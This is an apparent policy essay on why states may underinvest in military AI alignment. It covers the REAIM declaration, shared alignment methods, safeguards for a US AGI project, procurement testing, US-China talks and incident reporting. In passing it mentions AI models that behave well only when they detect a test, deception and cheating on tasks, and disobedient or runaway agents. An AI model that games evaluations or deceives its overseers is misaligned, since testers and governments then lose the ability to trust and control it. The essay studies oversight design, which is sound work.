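Ukraine endorsed an international declaration on military AI in 2026, but Russia did not. The declaration came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February, where 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. By July, the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) listed 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not India or Israel.

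RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes how the two leading AI powers withdrew their support over three summits:

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 by July | No | No |

Signing would have required very little of them, since the declaration is not binding. It invites states to promote robust testing, consider risk assessments, keep records that investigators can follow, and share information where national security allows. It names loss of control as a risk and warns that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it, but it sets no test for systems to pass. A government could comply by appointing a responsible official and improving its documentation, without delaying any weapon.

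The American and Chinese refusals are therefore weak evidence that either country would skimp on alignment. Trump's June memorandum already requires more assurance from US agencies than the declaration does, and China's white paper also calls for human control. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for some countries' reluctance, and an adviser to the summit said some governments disliked endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear their adversaries won't accept them. The refusals do suggest that Washington and Beijing see some value in avoiding even an unenforceable promise.

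The endorsements are weak evidence too, because the declaration contained no specific commitments on nuclear forces. It left out an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. A state can object to a resolution's wording and still keep people in charge of its missiles, but Britain, France and Pakistan all withheld support from the resolution and then endorsed the declaration.

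## What could make a state willing to pay for alignment?

Signing a declaration does not change what a state gains by skimping on alignment. Other proposals are meant to change those incentives by making alignment cheaper, giving someone inside a state program the power to insist on it, making it a condition of military contracts, or convincing a government that its rival is being careful too.

### Sharing alignment methods

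*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that governments publish their alignment methods while keeping their AI systems secret. They would release training code, tests, and the results of attempts to make models misbehave, so that anyone could repeat the work. A program that started late or was in a hurry could then adopt methods it had no time to develop. The essay argues that a government would lose no strategic advantage by publishing, because these methods protect against loss of control but don't help a rival train bigger models.

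A government that shared alignment methods with its rivals would probably lose some advantage. The essay concedes that some methods, such as training on human ratings, improve both alignment and capability. It suggests removing the details that help capability where possible and accepting a small loss where it isn't. Even a method that improves only alignment can strengthen a rival's army, because officers make fuller use of systems they trust.

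How much of its lead a state loses by publishing an alignment method depends on what its rival would have done otherwise. Suppose the state is on course to finish 180 days before its rival, and alignment takes 90 days. It publishes a method that cuts this to 30 days but also speeds up the rival's other work by 10 days. If the rival would have done the full 90 days of alignment, it now finishes 70 days sooner, and the lead shrinks to 110 days. If the rival would have skipped alignment but now uses the method, it finishes 20 days later, and the lead grows to 200 days. Publishing is therefore better for the leader when the rival would otherwise have skipped alignment, as long as the rival adopts the method.

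A state may not be able to avoid paying for alignment by relying on published research. A detector that reads one model's internal activity has to be rebuilt for another model, so published code saves design work but not all the computing power and testing time. A ministry with no skilled staff can't use the code at all. The most useful publications may also be the most sensitive, since a full account of a test would show an enemy where a model fails and help developers train models to pass the test.

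But secrecy doesn't always prevent sharing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the NNSA and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The NNSA and Anthropic also developed software that recognises dangerous nuclear requests, and other companies are learning the method through an industry body. The method protects against misuse, but a government could share an alignment test in the same way.

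*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* accepts that state agencies won't publish voluntarily. It argues that legislatures should force agencies to publish, as they force them to accept audits, but warns that exemptions for national security may come first.

### Safety features for a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how the United States could make a single government project to build AGI less dangerous. One priority is to keep reassessing how hard alignment is. Project staff would track problems such as deception and cheating on tasks. If the remedies kept working as models grew, alignment would look easier, and if they stopped working, the leaders would have reason to give up on building AGI quickly. The paper adds seven safety features:

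| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs more senior approval |
| Board | Civilian experts approve or refuse large training runs and uses of new models inside the project |
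| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
| Intelligence and planning | A separate body tracks rivals and prepares for crises |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with international agreements |
| Automated research | The Board limits how far AI may speed up AI research |

Several of these features depend on safety cases. Before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it new permissions, staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe. If they couldn't, the project would stop there. SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the people who say something is safe.

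Requiring a convincing safety case before training a much more capable model would make skimping harder, but it wouldn't reduce the time or money that alignment takes. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to write such a case by the time developers are ready to train the model, so pauses are likely. A government in a close race might refuse to adopt the rule, or drop it the first time it caused a long delay. A single American national project would at least have no domestic competitors, so it could keep its limits without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it.

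Letting any technical employee stop the work would cause little disruption if senior staff resolved false alarms quickly. If the project has 200 such employees and each raises one false alarm every five years, there will be 40 a year. The project loses less than half a percent of its running time if senior staff resolve each alarm within an hour, but 11% if each takes a day. The paper's requirement that senior staff approve longer halts therefore matters a great deal, and it also limits what a saboteur could do.

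Enforcement is harder inside a classified program, where outsiders wouldn't notice a broken rule. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the Board's decisions binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, offers a partial model. It has a legal right to enter the facilities, and the Energy Department must reply to its recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set binding rules for civilian reactors. An AI board would need the Safety Board's access to secret work and the Commission's power to set binding rules.

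The rules for choosing members would also matter. At most three of the nuclear safety board's five members may belong to one party. If an AI board had the same limit and needed four votes for its riskiest decisions, a president would have to persuade at least one member from outside the president's own party. A president who could dismiss members or leave seats empty might still get around this requirement.

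An inspector general could look for violations that the Board missed. Inspectors general can demand records, hear from whistleblowers and report to Congress, but few people have experience in both AI and auditing. Employees who raise concerns would also need protection. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical objections, ideally with members from outside the objector's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to speak for the objector, so that the objector can remain anonymous. None of these people could physically stop a determined president, but Congress could give them more power by releasing the money for each large training run only after the Board approved it.

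### Making alignment a condition of sale

A military that buys its models can make vendors compete on alignment by refusing models that fail alignment tests. NSPM-11 already makes assurance a condition of contracts, but it names no office that can reject a model. A stronger rule would give that power to testers who do not answer to the people buying the model.

Such a rule works only if officials rarely waive it. Suppose a contract would earn a vendor $100 million in profit, and extra alignment work costing $20 million would raise its model's chance of passing from 60% to 90%. The work adds $30 million in expected profit, so the vendor does it. If officials accept half of the models that fail, the work adds only $15 million, which is less than it costs, so the vendor skips it. Congress would have to write the testers' power into law to keep the Barrier Removal Board from granting such waivers.

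The rule would also conflict with the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding newly released models. If the tests take 45 days, a model will miss the deadline even if testers receive it on the day of its release, unless somebody extends the deadline, shortens the tests or waives them. An official whose superiors rank projects by speed will be tempted to waive them.

Now suppose the vendor hands over the model 30 days before release, the early access the government already asks companies for, and the testers finish on day 15. The deadline then helps alignment, because it gives vendors that want an early sale a reason to open their models to testers sooner. But if the military then spends 10 days retraining the model on its own material and testers need 10 more to check it, the model enters service on day 35. At METR's pace of progress, those five extra days leave the military with a time horizon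 about 3% shorter than if it had met the deadline, and a sensible deadline would allow for them.

The most serious objection is that vendors would compete to pass the tests rather than to build aligned models. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would win the contract. Testers could make this harder by examining the model's reasoning and internal activity, and by continuing to monitor it in service. The Pentagon has eight approved vendors, so it can reject one, but it could hardly reject all eight during a war. If every vendor failed, testers could still approve a model for some jobs and not others.

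### Talks between the United States and China

A government that is willing to pay for alignment may still skimp on it because it expects its rival to skimp. In the earlier two-state example, when a careless state beats a careful one 70% of the time, each state does better by being careful only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival is careful too.

Suppose a government is 40% confident that its rival is careful about alignment. A speech about safety from the rival barely helps, since a careless rival would probably give one too. If a careful rival would certainly give the speech and a careless one would give it 95% of the time, the government's confidence rises only to 41%. If the rival passed an inspection that careful rivals pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, confidence would rise to 67%, enough to make care worthwhile. If the rival failed, confidence would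 fall to about 9%, so an inspection can also start a race.

The agreements so far are mostly declarations, with little provision for inspection. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement gave neither side a way to check the other, and it probably ruled out nothing that either leader wanted to do. It also covered only the final decision, so a president could comply and still act on a false report of an attack from a misaligned warning system.

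In 2026 the two governments began a new series of talks:

| Date | Result | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | China announced a new AI dialogue | Washington at first made no matching announcement |
| September, United States | A first session, and agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents | How serious an incident must be, and what follows an alert |
| November, Shenzhen | Trump said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" | What "minimum" means |

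Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept chip export controls out of the September discussions. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But it would operate only after alignment had failed, and a government that used it would reveal what its AI could do and how poorly the government controlled it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel.

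Another part of the plan could support alignment more directly by making careful testing cheaper for both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither Xi nor Trump has promised to accept a delay. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for coordination to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, and that his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. The chip limits may slow a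 rival that might be careless, but they also give Chinese leaders less reason to think they would gain anything from restraint.

### Who can speak for the people who test?

In both governments, the people who can test advanced models seldom have the authority to stop them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and thinks it could block agreements even when both presidents want them.

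In the United States, CAISI has the government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't stop a release. The White House pushed out its new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The NSA has more influence and its own AI experts, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for talks with China.

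China's foreign ministry can negotiate but lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the ministries that regulate AI. China's best model testers work at institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which can't make commitments for the state. The Chinese military follows AI through its own channel, so a promise from the negotiators might not change what the military does.

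An earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had the same problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts mismatched with Chinese political and foreign policy officials, but Asia Society describes both delegations as generalists without authority over frontier models. The talks did not continue under the next US administration.

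Trade negotiators now run the US-China talks on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first session was part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University describes this as an advantage because the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. They are also used to trading concessions. But they may treat safety as something to exchange for soybeans or chips, and they don't command the armed forces whose AI most worries the other side.

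Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to begin by addressing misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It lists loss of control only among the most optimistic possibilities. Even successful talks might therefore do little for alignment at first, though they could introduce the testers to each other.

### Checking a rival's claims

Nuclear inspectors can tell whether a plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material by measuring how enriched its uranium is. An inspector at a data centre would find no comparable physical trace of what its chips had computed. Hastings-Woodhouse describes proposals to build the checks into the chips. A chip might need a licence to run, or be blocked from joining a large cluster. One group of designers thinks 18 months of concerted work could produce a convincing prototype, while RAND expects development and deployment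 to take several years.

These devices could help verify a limit on computing power, and therefore a pause or a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but they would not show whether a model was aligned. To check alignment, inspectors would have to examine the model or watch trusted software test it, and either could expose military secrets. Chinese researchers have argued that serious safety assessment requires access to the systems being assessed. Officials in Washington can easily interpret that argument as an attempt to obtain American technology.

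It is somewhat encouraging that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still Cold War rivals. A similar test for AI might start with an obsolete model that neither side minded exposing. Inspectors could hide a fault in the model and see whether the proposed checks caught it.

Better intelligence about rivals can also reduce the temptation to skimp. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the analysts who track rivals separate from the teams building AI, because those teams could exaggerate a threat to justify moving faster. But accurate intelligence won't reassure a government whose rival really is close.

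### When would a warning help?

An accident can make a state more careful or more reckless, depending on what its leaders learn from it. In the example with a 70% chance that carelessness wins, suppose an accident abroad persuades a government that a careless winner would cause disaster 50% of the time instead of 40%. Care then becomes its best choice whatever its rival does. But if the accident leaves that estimate at 40% and lowers the government's confidence that its rival is careful from 60% to 40%, the government should switch from care to carelessness.

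A rival's accident is therefore more likely to persuade a state to invest in alignment if it reveals a fault that every developer's models could share, and if the rival explains what went wrong and how it has responded. The US–China incident channel could carry that explanation if both countries used it to share such details as well as to raise the alarm.

Events that reveal a rival's strength are more likely to make a state speed up. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from ordinary trends. A leader who had cut safety tests during the panic would have taken a risk in response to a threat that was less sudden than it looked.

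Governments also need to hear about accidents in their own programs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time these reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast channel only helps if the unit that had the accident reports it.

Suppose a unit that reports a disobedient agent must stop using it for three months, while a unit that hides the incident and gets caught must stop for a year. Hiding the incident is then the better choice for the unit if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If an honest report means stopping for only one month, hiding is better only when that chance is below about 8%. A government that treats the first units to report a problem harshly could therefore get fewer reports and just as many accidents. Automatically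 sending the system's activity records to inspectors outside the unit would raise the chance of getting caught, so the government could learn from more accidents.
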